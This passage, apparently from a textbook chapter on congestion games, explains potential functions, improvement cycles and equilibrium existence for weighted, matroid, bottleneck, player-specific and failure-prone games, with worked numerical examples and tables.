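If unit costs never rise with load, we sort the list from lowest to highest. Suppose players of sizes 1, 2 and 4 can each use a private machine for 420 or join a shared machine, whose users split its fixed price of 840 in proportion to size. This is a smaller version of the earlier ten-player example of proportional shares.

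| Move | Unit cost on the shared machine | All unit costs, lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| All three share | 120 | 120, 120, 120 |
| The player of size 4 leaves | 280 | 105, 280, 280 |
| The player of size 2 leaves | 840 | 105, 210, 840 |
| The player of size 1 leaves | – | 105, 210, 420 |

Each departure raises the unit cost of the players left behind, but the list still falls because its first changed entry is lower.

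For the general proof, suppose a job moves from a to b and its new unit cost is w. Before the move, the unit cost on a was above w, or the job would not have moved. Any jobs already on b had a unit cost of at least w, because an arrival cannot raise the unit cost. After the move, all jobs on b are at w, and any jobs left on a are still above w. So the entries below w are unchanged, and the list has at least one more entry equal to w, in place of a higher one.

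Harks and Klimm point out this mirrored list for falling costs. It applies to proportional shares of any fixed prices.

### From a list to a potential

A finite game has finitely many lists, so we can number them from lowest to highest. Every improving move lowers the number of the outcome's list, so this number is a generalized ordinal potential.

A formula can also produce a suitable number. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2009), in *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property*, raise each entry to a large power M and add up the results. Suppose two lists, sorted from highest to lowest, first differ where one has u and the other has a smaller number u′. The list with u has the larger sum once (u/u′)ᴹ exceeds the number of jobs, because every remaining entry in the other list is at most u′. In the example with x² and 5x, the closest two different unit costs, by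 ratio, are 16 and 15. M = 18 is enough, because (16/15)¹⁸ is about 3.2 and there are three jobs. For positive costs that fall with load, minus the sum of 1/costᴹ works the same way.

Neither number measures how much the mover gains, and in general no function can. Suppose that, in the same example, job 3 stays on B while jobs 1 and 2 start on A, switch to B one after the other, and then return in the same order. Job 1's unit cost changes by 11 and −29 at its two moves, and job 2's changes by 26 and −16. The totals are −18 and 10, which would cancel if job 2's changes counted 1.8 times as much as job 1's. If job 3 stays on A instead, the totals are −30 and 16, which would cancel only with a factor of 1.875. A weighted potential would need the same factor in both cases, so the game has no weighted potential and therefore no exact one.

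It also matters that the list has one entry for each job. Harks and colleagues show that if some costs are constant, a list of the machines' costs can rise when a job makes an improving move. Suppose two jobs of size 1 are on a machine that always costs 10, and one moves to a machine whose cost equals its load. The jobs' costs go from 10, 10 to 10, 1, while the machines' costs go from 10, 0 to 10, 1. If every cost strictly rises with load, a list of machine costs works too.

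### Mixing rising and falling costs

Both proofs fail if costs rise with load on some machines and fall on others. Harks and Klimm give an example with three jobs of sizes 1, 2 and 4 and three machines, F, G and H. The table shows the unit costs, which never fall with load on F and H and never rise with load on G.

| Machine | Load 1 | Load 2 | Load 3 | Load 4 | Load 5 | Load 6 | Open to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
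| F | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2, 4 |
| G | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| H | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1, 4 |

Suppose jobs 1 and 2 start on G and job 4 starts on H.

| Job that moves | From | To | Unit cost before | Unit cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | G | F | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | G | H | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | H | F | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | F | G | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | H | G | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | F | H | 3 | 2 |

These moves bring every job back to the machine it started on. Job 2 can gain by switching in the only two outcomes outside the cycle, so the game has no equilibrium.

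The first two moves show why neither list works. When job 2 leaves G, job 1 loses its discount and its unit cost rises from 1 to 5, so the list from highest to lowest rises from 2, 1, 1 to 5, 2, 0. When job 1 joins H, job 4's unit cost rises from 2 to 4, so the list from lowest to highest rises from 0, 2, 5 to 0, 4, 4. A departure can hurt the jobs left behind only on a machine with falling costs, and an arrival can hurt the jobs already there only on a machine with rising costs.

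The game needs jobs of different sizes, since Rosenthal's potential covers any mixture of costs for equal jobs. It also needs at least three jobs, since Harks and Klimm prove that two jobs always have an equilibrium if every machine's cost is monotone, whichever machines each job can use. The earlier example of a car and a truck on two identical roads shows that an equilibrium can fail to exist for two jobs if costs are not monotone.

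### Equilibria without a potential when all machines are open to all jobs

In the three-job example, each machine is unavailable to one job. If every job can use every machine and each machine's cost is monotone, Harks and Klimm prove that an equilibrium exists for any number of jobs.

The procedure starts with all jobs on the falling-cost machine that is cheapest for their total load. If any job gains by switching to a machine with rising costs, the smallest job does too, because it adds the least load there. So the smallest job switches. The jobs on rising-cost machines then make best responses among those machines until none can improve. The remaining jobs move to whichever falling-cost machine is now cheapest for their combined load, and the procedure repeats.

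A job that has left never gains by returning. Each departure reduces the load on the falling-cost machines, so their unit costs do not fall. The jobs also leave in order from smallest to largest, so no job that left earlier would bring back more load than the latest one to leave. Harks and Klimm show by induction that the cost of returning exceeds the highest unit cost among the jobs that have left. The procedure therefore ends in an equilibrium after at most one round per job.

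Players who make arbitrary improving moves may never reach it. In another of Harks and Klimm's examples, jobs of sizes 1 and 2 can each use any of five machines, and only machine P has a falling cost.

| Machine | Load 1 | Load 2 | Load 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| R | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| S | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| T | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Both jobs start on P, at a unit cost of 3.

| Job that moves | From | To | Unit cost before | Unit cost after |
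|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P | Q | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | P | Q | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | Q | R | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | Q | S | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | R | S | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | S | T | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | S | P | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | T | P | 6 | 3 |

After eight improving moves, both jobs are back on P. The first move raises job 1's unit cost from 3 to 10, and the later moves gradually bring the costs back down. The procedure above avoids this cycle by moving job 1 from P to S, at a unit cost of 1, and then job 2 from P to Q, at a unit cost of 2. Neither job can then improve by moving.

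### Players who need several resources

A player may need several machines at once, for example to store three copies of a file. The earlier matroid theorem still guarantees an equilibrium if no cost falls with load and each player can adjust its choice one machine at a time.

A player's strategies form the bases of a matroid if they satisfy an exchange condition. For any two strategies S and S′, and every resource e in S but not in S′, replacing e in S with some resource f that is in S′ but not in S must give another permitted strategy. All of the player's strategies therefore contain the same number of resources. The condition holds when a player may choose any single machine, or any three machines, from a list. It fails when a player must choose either machines 1 and 2 or machines 3 and 4, because replacing machine 1 with 3 or 4 gives a pair that is not permitted.

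In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific and Weighted Congestion Games*, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking prove the theorem even when players have different sizes and different matroids.

The first step is to show that a player who can improve at all can improve by a single swap. Let S′ be a strategy that lowers the player's cost and differs from the current strategy S in as few resources as possible. Suppose it differs in more than one. Every matroid also has a stronger exchange property, which gives a resource e in S and a resource f in S′ such that replacing e with f in S and replacing f with e in S′ both produce permitted strategies. By the choice of S′, the single swap in S is not an improvement, so f costs the player at least as much as e. Replacing f with e in S′ therefore does not raise its cost. The result is an improvement that differs from S in fewer resources than S′ does, which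 contradicts the choice of S′.

A single swap is like a job changing machines, so we can list the unit cost for each player and each resource they use. If we sort this list from highest to lowest, the earlier proof shows that every improving swap lowers it. Ackermann and colleagues instead list each resource's cost and load, using load to break ties in cost, which avoids the problem with constant costs. If all costs fall with load, the mirrored list, sorted from lowest to highest, proves in the same way that an equilibrium exists.

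The list does not always fall when a player swaps several resources at once. In Milchtaich's earlier improvement cycle on two stretches of parallel roads, each player chooses one road from each pair, so the strategies form a matroid, but every move changes both roads. If the small player began by replacing only road 1 with road 2, its cost would be 1.35, and the players would be at an equilibrium in which they share no road.

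Ackermann and colleagues consider "lazy" best responses, which a player can reach by swapping one resource at a time, lowering its cost with each swap. A best response that changes as few resources as possible is always lazy. Players who make only lazy best responses must reach an equilibrium. Other best responses can cycle in at least one game where some costs stay constant over a range of loads. Ackermann and colleagues leave open whether they can also cycle when every cost strictly rises with load.

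Reaching an equilibrium can take a long time even when each job chooses only one machine. Ackermann and colleagues construct games in which the number of best responses before equilibrium grows faster than any fixed power of the game's size, although all jobs have size 1 or 2 and the costs are small. The earlier bound of n²m moves applies only to jobs of equal size.

*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) shows that best responses can quickly find a pure perfect equilibrium when players are of equal size and all have the same matroid strategies. Roughly, an equilibrium is perfect if it survives when every player has a tiny chance of choosing any strategy by mistake. The proof adds these mistakes to the game and shows that the resulting game is equivalent to another matroid congestion game, so best responses still end quickly.

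### One resource against two

Ackermann and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition on each player's own strategies guarantees an equilibrium under rising costs. Their smallest counterexample has a large player of size 2 and a small player of size 1. The large player uses either resource x alone or both y and z, and the small player uses either y alone or both x and z. Neither player can change strategy by swapping a single resource for another. Each player's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources it uses.

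| Resource | Load 1 | Load 2 | Load 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| y | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| z | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the large player starts on x and the small player on y.

| Player who moves | New strategy | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | y and z | 20 | 19 |
| Small | x and z | 15 | 11 |
| Large | x | 22 | 21 |
| Small | y | 24 | 5 |

These are the game's only four outcomes, so it has no equilibrium. In the first move, the large player switches from a resource that costs 20 to two that cost 15 and 4. Each new resource costs less than the old one, but the player has to compare the old cost with the sum of the new ones. The small player's next move raises the large player's cost on z from 4 to 10, which makes the sum too high.

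Any structure that is not a matroid contains a choice like this one, provided no strategy contains another. Ackermann and colleagues show that such a structure always has three resources a, b and c for which we can set the costs of all the other resources so that only these three matter. The player's best strategy contains a but neither b nor c if the cost of a is low enough compared with the combined cost of b and c, and it contains b and c but not a if the cost of a is high enough. We can then let the two players' resources overlap as in the example and scale up the example's costs until the differences are large enough. If one strategy contains another, we can ignore the larger one, because extra resources never lower the player's total cost when costs are not negative.

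The theorem's condition applies to each player's strategies separately, and the counterexample depends on choosing which resources the players share. That choice is not available if all players travel through the same network. For instance, the routes in Milchtaich's network with a common road and a bypass do not form a matroid, because two of them use two roads and the third uses one, but the network still guarantees an equilibrium.

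### Paying only for the most expensive resource

The speed of a connection often depends on its slowest link. Bottleneck congestion games model this by making a player's cost the highest cost among its resources instead of their sum. When each player chooses only one machine, the two rules give the same cost.

Under this rule, the two players in the last example do have an equilibrium. From the same starting point, the large player switches to y and z and cuts its cost from 20 to 15. The small player then switches to x and z and cuts its cost from 15 to 10. The large player's cost is now 12 and would be 21 on x, so play stops. The players' costs, listed from highest to lowest, go from (20, 5) to (15, 15) to (12, 10).

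Harks and colleagues prove that if an extra user never lowers a resource's cost, this list falls at every improving move in every bottleneck game, whatever strategies the players have. A resource's cost may depend on exactly who uses it, as when nearby wireless transmitters interfere. Suppose the mover's cost was v before the move. After the move its cost is less than v, so every resource it now uses costs less than v. Only the resources it joined can have risen in cost, so no player's cost can have risen to v or above. A player whose cost was above v still has the same cost, because the mover neither used nor joined the resource that sets that player's cost. So the entries above v are unchanged, and fewer entries equal v.

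The same argument works if several players move together and all of them gain. If v is the highest old cost in the group, every member's new cost is below v. The outcome with the lowest list is therefore a strong equilibrium. Choosing a single machine is a special case, so jobs of different sizes with rising costs also always have a strong equilibrium.

Harks and colleagues call the general idea the lexicographical improvement property. A finite game has it if some list of nonnegative numbers, computed from the outcome and sorted from highest to lowest, falls in dictionary order whenever a player or group makes an improving move. They prove that this is equivalent to the existence of a potential, a single number that falls with every such move. It is also equivalent to the absence of cycles of such moves. The list therefore covers no extra finite games, but it is a way to find a potential.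 One can often guess the list from the costs, whereas the numerical potential may need a very large power M.

The equivalence requires finitely many outcomes. If players can divide their traffic continuously, a real-valued function that ranks all the lists in dictionary order may not exist. The players' costs can also jump. Suppose a player has one unit of traffic and two roads, one whose cost equals its load and one whose cost is always 2. The player pays 1 if it uses only the first road, but 2 if it sends any traffic over the second. Harks and colleagues avoid both problems by listing each road's cost together with its load, and prove that a strong equilibrium still exists if costs are continuous and never fall with load.

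The outcome with the lowest list also minimizes the highest cost any player bears. It is fair in a further sense, because lowering one player's cost requires raising the cost of another player whose cost is already at least as high. Other strong equilibria can have much higher total costs. Harks and colleagues describe an n-player network game in which one strong equilibrium has a total cost of 1 and another has a total cost of n.

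### Between the sum and the maximum

Some players may care about the sum of their costs but give extra weight to the highest ones. Feldotto, Leder and Skopalik (2018), in *Congestion Games with Complementarities*, study players who use resources with costs c₁, c₂, … and pay

(c₁ᵖ + c₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p),

where p is at least 1. At p = 1 this is the sum, and as p grows it approaches the maximum.

If all players have the same size and the same p, an equilibrium exists for any sets of strategies. Raising each resource's cost to the power p gives a Rosenthal game in which a player's total cost is the p-th power of their cost in the original game. A player's cost falls exactly when its p-th power falls, so Rosenthal's potential for the new game is a generalized ordinal potential for the original.

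If the players have different values of p, they can disagree about which of two strategies is cheaper even when they face the same costs. For costs of 3 and 3 compared with a single cost of 5, a player who adds prefers the single resource, while a player who pays the maximum prefers the pair. Feldotto and colleagues show that for any two different values of p, some two-player game has no equilibrium. There is always an approximate one, in which no player can cut its cost by more than a factor of

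d^(½(1/p − 1/q)),

where p and q are the lowest and highest values among the players and d is the largest number of resources in a strategy. With p = 1, q = 2 and 16 resources, the factor is 2. No smaller factor works for all games.

With matroid strategies, players only need to compare one resource with another, and the exact value of p no longer matters. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond*, by Kenjiro Takazawa, extends this to players of different sizes. All strategies have the same number of resources, and all players use the same rule to combine the costs of their resources. Takazawa proves that an equilibrium exists under two conditions. First, the rule must rank any two costs consistently. Replacing a cost of 3 with a cost of 5, for example, must either never help the player or never hurt, whatever the player's other costs are. Second,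 more users must never make a resource better for the player. The sum, the maximum and the formula with p all satisfy the first condition. A player who wants its two costs to be as close together as possible violates it, because going from 3 to 5 helps if the other cost is 5 and hurts if it is 3.

The single-swap argument needs consistent ranking, meaning that if f is no better than e in the current strategy, it is no better in any other. Takazawa then uses a list of resources, each with its cost and number of users, and shows that every improving swap lowers this list. Since a resource's cost may depend on which players use it, the theorem covers players of different sizes as a special case.

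Takazawa also considers players who minimize a weighted average of the sum and the maximum of their resource costs, each with their own weights. With matroid strategies, the set of resources with the lowest sum also has the lowest maximum. If it contained a resource with a higher cost than every resource in some other strategy, the player could swap that resource for one from the other strategy and lower the sum. A strategy with the lowest sum is therefore best for a player whatever their weights, so an equilibrium of the game in which everyone minimizes the sum is also an equilibrium here. This holds as long as both parts of the average rank the resources the same way. If the sum measures delay and the maximum measures something unrelated, a matroid game may have no equilibrium.

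### Jobs that can be divided

The first example in this section, with unit costs of x² and 5x, has two equilibria. Either job 3 runs alone on B while jobs 1 and 2 share A, or the machines are swapped. If each player could divide its job between the machines to minimise its own total cost, there would be only one equilibrium, with about 3.29 units on A, about 2.71 on B, and part of every job on each machine.

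Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, proves that the equilibrium is unique in all such games with a divisible version of matroid strategies. Each player divides a fixed amount among resources, with a limit on how much it can put on each group of them. These limits form a polymatroid, which means that adding a resource to a group raises the limit by no more than adding it to a smaller group within that group. The unit costs must be smooth, strictly increasing and convex, but they may differ between players.

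The proof compares two supposed equilibria and finds a shift of load that a player could make in one and reverse in the other. This is a continuous form of the exchange property that lets e and f trade places between two strategies. The shift may involve more than two resources, because a shift between two may not meet all the conditions the comparison requires.

Harks also gives an efficient algorithm for finding the equilibrium when unit costs are affine and strictly rising and the limits are whole numbers. The algorithm first makes the players allocate their jobs in large packets, then repeatedly halves the packet size. Equilibria for successive packet sizes are close together, so each round rearranges only a small part of the load.

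## Drivers who feel the same delay differently

Drivers in the same traffic can have different costs, for example because one is in more of a hurry or pays a higher toll. Suppose all players have the same size, but player i has its own cost cᵢᵣ(k) on resource r when k players use it. Contributions on the resource balance between players i and j if

cᵢᵣ(k + 1) − cᵢᵣ(k) = cⱼᵣ(k + 1) − cⱼᵣ(k)

for every k from 1 upwards. Their costs then always change by the same amount as the load changes, so they differ only by a constant.

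### Costs that differ by a constant

We can write such a cost as cᵣ(k) + bᵢᵣ, where only the constant bᵢᵣ depends on the player. Since contributions balance, the game has an exact potential, whatever the paths and whether cᵣ rises or falls. It is Rosenthal's potential plus the constants that the players pay:

Φ(s) = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ)] + Σᵢ Σᵣ bᵢᵣ,

where the last sum covers the resources in player i's strategy. Tiemann (2007), in *Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information*, credits this result to Facchini and co-authors.

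Suppose road A costs 2k and road B costs 3k, and driver 2 must also pay a toll of 3 on A. If both drivers are on A, driver 2 pays 7 and Φ is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Switching to B lowers driver 2's cost to 3 and Φ to 5.

A very large constant for one driver on a road keeps that driver off it. Tiemann uses such constants to reserve roads for individual drivers, and these roads connect the drivers' different origins and destinations to one common origin and one common destination. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PLS-complete even if all drivers make the same journey. If the drivers are identical and costs never fall with load, an efficient method exists.

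### Costs that differ by a factor

A driver in a hurry may count every minute of delay twice. If each driver's factor is the same on every road, dividing that driver's costs by the factor gives a Rosenthal game, so the original game has a weighted potential for any paths. The factor may also vary by road, for example if a driver minds delays more in a tunnel than on a bridge. Driver i's cost on road r is then aᵢᵣ × gᵣ(k), and there may be no single weight for each driver that balances the effects on every road.

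If each player chooses one road and all costs are positive, logarithms turn the factors into constants:

log(aᵢᵣ × gᵣ(k)) = log gᵣ(k) + log aᵢᵣ.

The game with logarithmic costs has an exact potential. Its improving moves are the same as in the original game, because a cost falls exactly when its logarithm falls. Undoing the logarithm gives a potential that is a product:

Φ(s) = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ × Πᵣ [gᵣ(1) × gᵣ(2) × … × gᵣ(nᵣ)],

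where aᵢ is player i's factor on the road it uses. A move that cuts the mover's cost by a third also cuts Φ by a third. This is a generalized ordinal potential, but in general not an exact or weighted one. Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues (2007), in *Congestion games with player-specific constants*, treat additive and multiplicative constants together, as two ways of combining a common delay with a personal constant.

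When costs are proportional to the number of users, gᵣ(k) = k and the second part of Φ is the product of nᵣ! over all roads. *Routing (Un-) Splittable Flow in Games with Player-Specific Linear Latency Functions* (Gairing, Monien and Tiemann, 2006) uses this function to prove that every sequence of improving moves on parallel roads is finite.

Suppose two drivers choose among roads A, B and C. Each driver's cost is the number of drivers on the chosen road, except that driver 2's cost on A is three times that number. With both on A, Φ is 1 × 3 × 2! = 6. If driver 1 moves to B, driver 1's cost halves from 2 to 1 and Φ halves to 3. If driver 2 then also moves to B, driver 2's cost and Φ both fall from 3 to 2.

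This game has no weighted potential. If the drivers then return to A in the same order, driver 1's changes in cost add up to −2 and driver 2's to 4, so driver 2's weight would have to be twice driver 1's. The same four steps between B and C give −2 and 2, which would require equal weights.

### Costs with different shapes

In Milchtaich's 1996 model, players can have any cost functions that never fall with load, as long as each player chooses a single resource. With only two roads, improving moves still always end. Suppose they formed a cycle, and consider a move that brings road 2 to its highest load in the cycle. From then on, road 2 is never more crowded than it was just after this move, and road 1 is never less crowded. The driver who made the move therefore never has a reason to return, but a cycle would require it.

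With three roads, even two drivers can keep switching in a cycle. Suppose driver 1's cost is 1 on road 1 when alone and 4 when sharing it, and always 2 on road 2 and 3 on road 3. Driver 2's cost is 1 on road 2 when alone and 4 when sharing it, and always 2 on road 1 and 3 on road 3. Driver 1 starts on road 3 and driver 2 on road 2. Driver 1 then moves to road 2, driver 2 to road 3, driver 1 to road 1, driver 2 to road 1, driver 1 to road 3 and driver 2 to road 2. Each move lowers the mover's cost by 1, and the last one restores the starting position. The cycle requires drivers to sometimes pass up better moves, since Milchtaich proves that two players who always make best responses must stop.

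Three players can cycle even when every move is a best response. The version of Milchtaich's example below uses whole-number costs from Tiemann, where k is the number of drivers on the road.

| | Road A | Road B | Road C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 100k | k + 10 | 10k |
| Driver 2 | 10k | 100k | k + 10 |
| Driver 3 | k + 10 | 10k | 100k |

At the start, driver 1 is on B, and drivers 2 and 3 are on A.

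| Driver who moves | From | To | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | A | C | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | A | B | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | C | B | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | C | A | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | B | A | 20 | 12 |

Each driver has a favourite road that costs 10 alone and 20 shared, and a second choice that costs 11 alone and 12 shared. Road C is driver 1's favourite and driver 2's second choice, so sharing it raises driver 1's cost by 10 but driver 2's by only 1. Six moves, each of which lowers the mover's cost, bring everyone back to the start, so the game has no potential of any kind.

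The game nevertheless has two equilibria. In one, each driver is alone on their favourite road and has a cost of 10. In the other, each is alone on their second choice and has a cost of 11.

### Why an equilibrium still exists

Milchtaich proves that all these single-resource games have an equilibrium if no player's cost falls with load. The proof adds players one at a time. Suppose the players already present are in equilibrium, and a newcomer takes its best road. Only players on that road can now have a reason to move, because the load on every other road is unchanged. If one of them moves to its best road, the first road returns to its old load and the second has one extra user. Someone may then leave the second road, and so on.

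At every point in this chain, exactly one road has one more user than before the newcomer arrived. When a player moves, the road it chooses gets the extra user and all the others are at their old loads. Later in the chain, that road can't become more crowded and no other road can become less crowded, so the player never wants to move again. The chain must therefore end. The players who stayed put then have no reason to move either. If any of those on the last road wanted to move, the chain would continue, and the others face the same load as before on their own roads and at least the same load elsewhere. Adding all n players this way takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, counting each player's arrival as one.

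This shows that an equilibrium exists, but players who are all present from the start may not be near one. Milchtaich therefore also proves that from any outcome, some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium. One player stays fixed while the others reach an equilibrium among themselves, which is possible by induction. The fixed player then moves to its best road. Its arrival starts a chain like the one above, and its departure may start another, in which one player fills the vacancy, a second fills the vacancy left by the first, and so on.

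The second chain also ends. During it, no road has more users than it had before the vacancy appeared, so a player who fills a vacancy keeps its lower cost or improves on it. The player does not return to a road it left, because that would restore the higher cost it had there. With m roads, each player can therefore move at most m − 1 times in this chain. The whole procedure takes at most m × n(n + 1)/2 moves.

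With a potential, every sequence of improving moves would end. This argument provides only one sequence that does, but that is enough if the next player to move is chosen at random. At every stage of the cycle in the three-driver example, two drivers can gain by moving. One of them continues the cycle, while a best response by the other leads straight to an equilibrium. At the start, driver 2 could move from A to C before driver 1 moves, and all three would then have a cost of 11. If a fair coin picks between the two drivers at every stage, the chance that play is still cycling after ten moves is 1 in 1,024. More generally, Milchtaich shows that best responses reach an equilibrium with probability 1 if every player who could gain always has at least some fixed positive chance of moving next.

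The proof requires that crowding never benefits anyone. Milchtaich and Zalkind, in *Games with Congestion-Averse and Congestion-Seeking Players*, consider identical resources and two types of player, one that avoids crowding and one that seeks it. With one player of each type and two resources, there is no equilibrium, as in matching pennies. With n players, of whom q ≥ 1 seek crowding and at least one avoids it, and m resources, an equilibrium exists if and only if (n − 1)/m is a whole number or is less than q − 1. If q is large enough, all the seekers can gather on one resource while the avoiders spread out over the rest. Otherwise, the players have to divide so that one resource has exactly one more user than each of the others.

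### Players who also differ in size

Milchtaich shows that three players on three parallel roads may have no equilibrium if they have both their own cost functions and different sizes. The following costs are simpler than the paper's but create the same conflict. Players 1, 2 and 3 have sizes 1, 2 and 3, and all can use a common road whose cost to each user equals the total load on it.

| Player | Alternative to the common road | Cost of the alternative |
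|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road B | 3.5 |
| 2 | Road B | 2.5 without player 1, 5.5 with player 1 |
| 3 | Road A | 4.5 |

Player 1's cost on the common road is at most 3 without player 3 and at least 4 with player 3, so player 1 wants to be there exactly when player 3 is not. Player 3's cost there is at most 4 without player 2 and at least 5 with player 2, so player 3 wants to be there exactly when player 2 is not. If player 1 is on the common road, player 2's cost would be at least 3 there but only 2.5 on B. If player 1 is on B, player 2's cost would be at most 5 on the common road and 5.5 on B. So player 2 wants to be on the common road exactly when player 1 is not. As with the three link buyers earlier, an equilibrium would require users and non-users of the common road to alternate around a ring of three, which is impossible.

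Additive constants are easier to handle because they do not affect how much one player's arrival changes another's cost. If costs per unit of size are affine and differ between players only in these constants, players of different sizes still have an exact potential for any paths. To get it, we replace bᵣLᵣ in the earlier potential for cars and trucks with the sum of dᵢbᵢᵣ over the users i of r. Tiemann gives the same function multiplied by 2.

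For other rising costs, a game may have no potential even when each player chooses a single road. Tiemann gives a best-response cycle for players of sizes 2, 1 and 1 on three roads, but proves that such games with three players always have an equilibrium. The thesis left the case of four or more players open.

The product potential fails too. Gairing and colleagues construct an improvement cycle for players of sizes 1, 2 and 79 on 11 parallel roads, where each player's cost is proportional to the load. They cite a result by Georgiou and co-authors that such games always have an equilibrium when there are three players.

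### Longer routes

The argument with logarithms also fails when a player pays for several roads, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Gairing and colleagues show that two stretches of parallel roads can produce an improvement cycle, even with two players of equal size and proportional costs. Tiemann points out that sequences of best responses still end on such stretches, because a best response is best on each stretch separately. It therefore never raises the product for either stretch, and lowers at least one of the two products.

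Other networks may have no equilibrium. In an example from Tiemann, three drivers have routes with at most two roads. The numbers of drivers on roads X, Y and Z are x, y and z. All other roads are private, and the table includes their costs.

| Driver | First route | Cost | Second route | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y | 100x + 3y | Private road | 150 |
| 2 | Y | 100y + 3 | Z | 3z + 150 |
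| 3 | Z | 100z + 3 | X | 3x + 150 |

Each driver's first route costs 103 or 106 if nobody else uses its road with the factor of 100, and more than 200 otherwise. The second route costs between 150 and 156. Suppose driver 1 takes its first route. Driver 2 then avoids Y and goes through Z, driver 3 avoids Z and goes through X, and driver 1 would do better on its private road. If driver 1 takes that road, driver 2 uses Y, driver 3 uses Z, and driver 1 would do better to return to X. The game therefore has no equilibrium, although every cost is proportional to the number of users.

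Gairing and colleagues cite Monderer's proof that every finite game can be written as a congestion game with personal cost functions if the strategies are unrestricted. Ackermann and Skopalik (2010), in *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games*, show that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete for both one-way and two-way roads. But Milchtaich's existence theorem extends to players with matroid strategies, who can improve by swapping one resource at a time.

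### Providers that may fail

Players may also value the same resource differently because of the other resources they are using. Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Congestion Games with Load-Dependent Failures*, study players who each have a task and can give it to any number of identical providers. A provider with k users charges each user c(k) and fails with probability f(k), independently of the other providers. Player i receives a benefit vᵢ if at least one of its providers succeeds, and pays all of its providers whether or not they succeed.

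If the failure probability is a constant f, a player with m providers has an expected benefit of vᵢ(1 − fᵐ), which depends only on its own choice. Subtracting every player's expected benefit from Rosenthal's potential gives an exact potential for the players' net costs. This works whether charges rise or fall with load, and it also works when providers differ.

If failures become more likely with load, the effects need not balance. Suppose a provider fails with probability 0.1 for one user and 0.3 for two, and each player's benefit is 100. Player 1 uses only provider A, while player 2 uses A and has B to itself. Sharing A reduces player 1's expected benefit by 20 but player 2's by only 2, because a failure of A matters to player 2 only if B fails as well. The change in A's charge is the same for both. If the players take turns joining and leaving A while player 2 keeps B, their payoff changes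 over the four steps do not sum to zero, so the game has no exact potential.

Penn and colleagues nevertheless prove that an equilibrium exists if charges never fall as load rises. They first show that any player who can improve can do so by adding, dropping or swapping one provider. They then consider outcomes in which all providers have the same load and nobody gains by dropping or swapping. From these they select the outcomes with the highest load, and from those, the ones with the highest total utility. At least one of the selected outcomes must be an equilibrium. If somebody gained by adding a provider in every one of them, Penn and colleagues could start from a suitable one and add users to providers, rearranging some choices, until all providers had the same higher load and still nobody gained by dropping or swapping, which would contradict the choice of the highest load.

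If charges fall as load rises, there may be no equilibrium. In the paper's example, two players can use two providers, each of which charges 1 to a lone user and 0.25 to each of two users. A provider fails with probability 0.01 when it has one user and 0.26 when it has two. Success is worth 1.1 to player 1 and 4 to player 2. When each player uses one provider, sharing it saves each of them 0.75 in charges but lowers the chance of success by 0.25. That reduces player 1's expected benefit by 0.275 and player 2's by 1, so player 1 wants to share and player 2 does not. Using both providers or neither is never a best response to a player who uses one, and player 1 always does best with one. Therefore, whatever the two players choose, at least one of them wants to change, as in matching pennies.

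| Failure probability | Charges never fall with load | Charges fall with load |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exact potential | Exact potential |
| Rises with load | Equilibrium, but not always an exact potential | Sometimes no equilibrium |

### Paying only the cheapest provider that succeeds

A game with constant failure probabilities may still have no potential if players' costs are defined differently. In Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz (2011), *Congestion games with failures*, a player's cost is the lowest cost among its providers that succeed, as when only the fastest delivery matters. If they all fail, player i has a fixed cost Wᵢ. Cost functions can differ by player and provider, but none decreases with load.

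A backup again causes an imbalance. Suppose every provider fails half the time, and sharing A raises its cost by 4. The expected cost of a player who uses only A rises by 2. For a player who also uses B, which costs less, it rises by only 1, because that player incurs A's cost only when A succeeds and B fails. Penn and colleagues show that a game with identical players and identical providers has an exact potential only if costs do not depend on load.

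Improving moves can also cycle. In one example, two players choose among four providers, and a player whose providers all fail pays 2. Player 1 pays 1 for provider 1 when using it alone and 3 when sharing it, and player 2 faces the same costs for provider 4. All other costs are 2. Suppose each provider fails half the time, player 1 starts with all four providers, and player 2 starts with providers 1 and 3.

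| Player who moves | New providers | Expected cost before | Expected cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2.0625 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2.25 | 2 |

An equilibrium always exists, because a player can decide about each provider separately. Adding a provider that costs less than Wᵢ never hurts, and it helps if all the others fail. Removing the most expensive provider helps if it costs more than Wᵢ. So a choice is a best response exactly when it includes every provider that would cost less than Wᵢ and none that would cost more. This rule does not depend on the failure probabilities, so neither do the equilibria.

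To find an equilibrium, Penn and colleagues take one provider at a time and determine the highest load each player would accept there. They then admit players in descending order of that load, stopping when the next player would find the provider too crowded.

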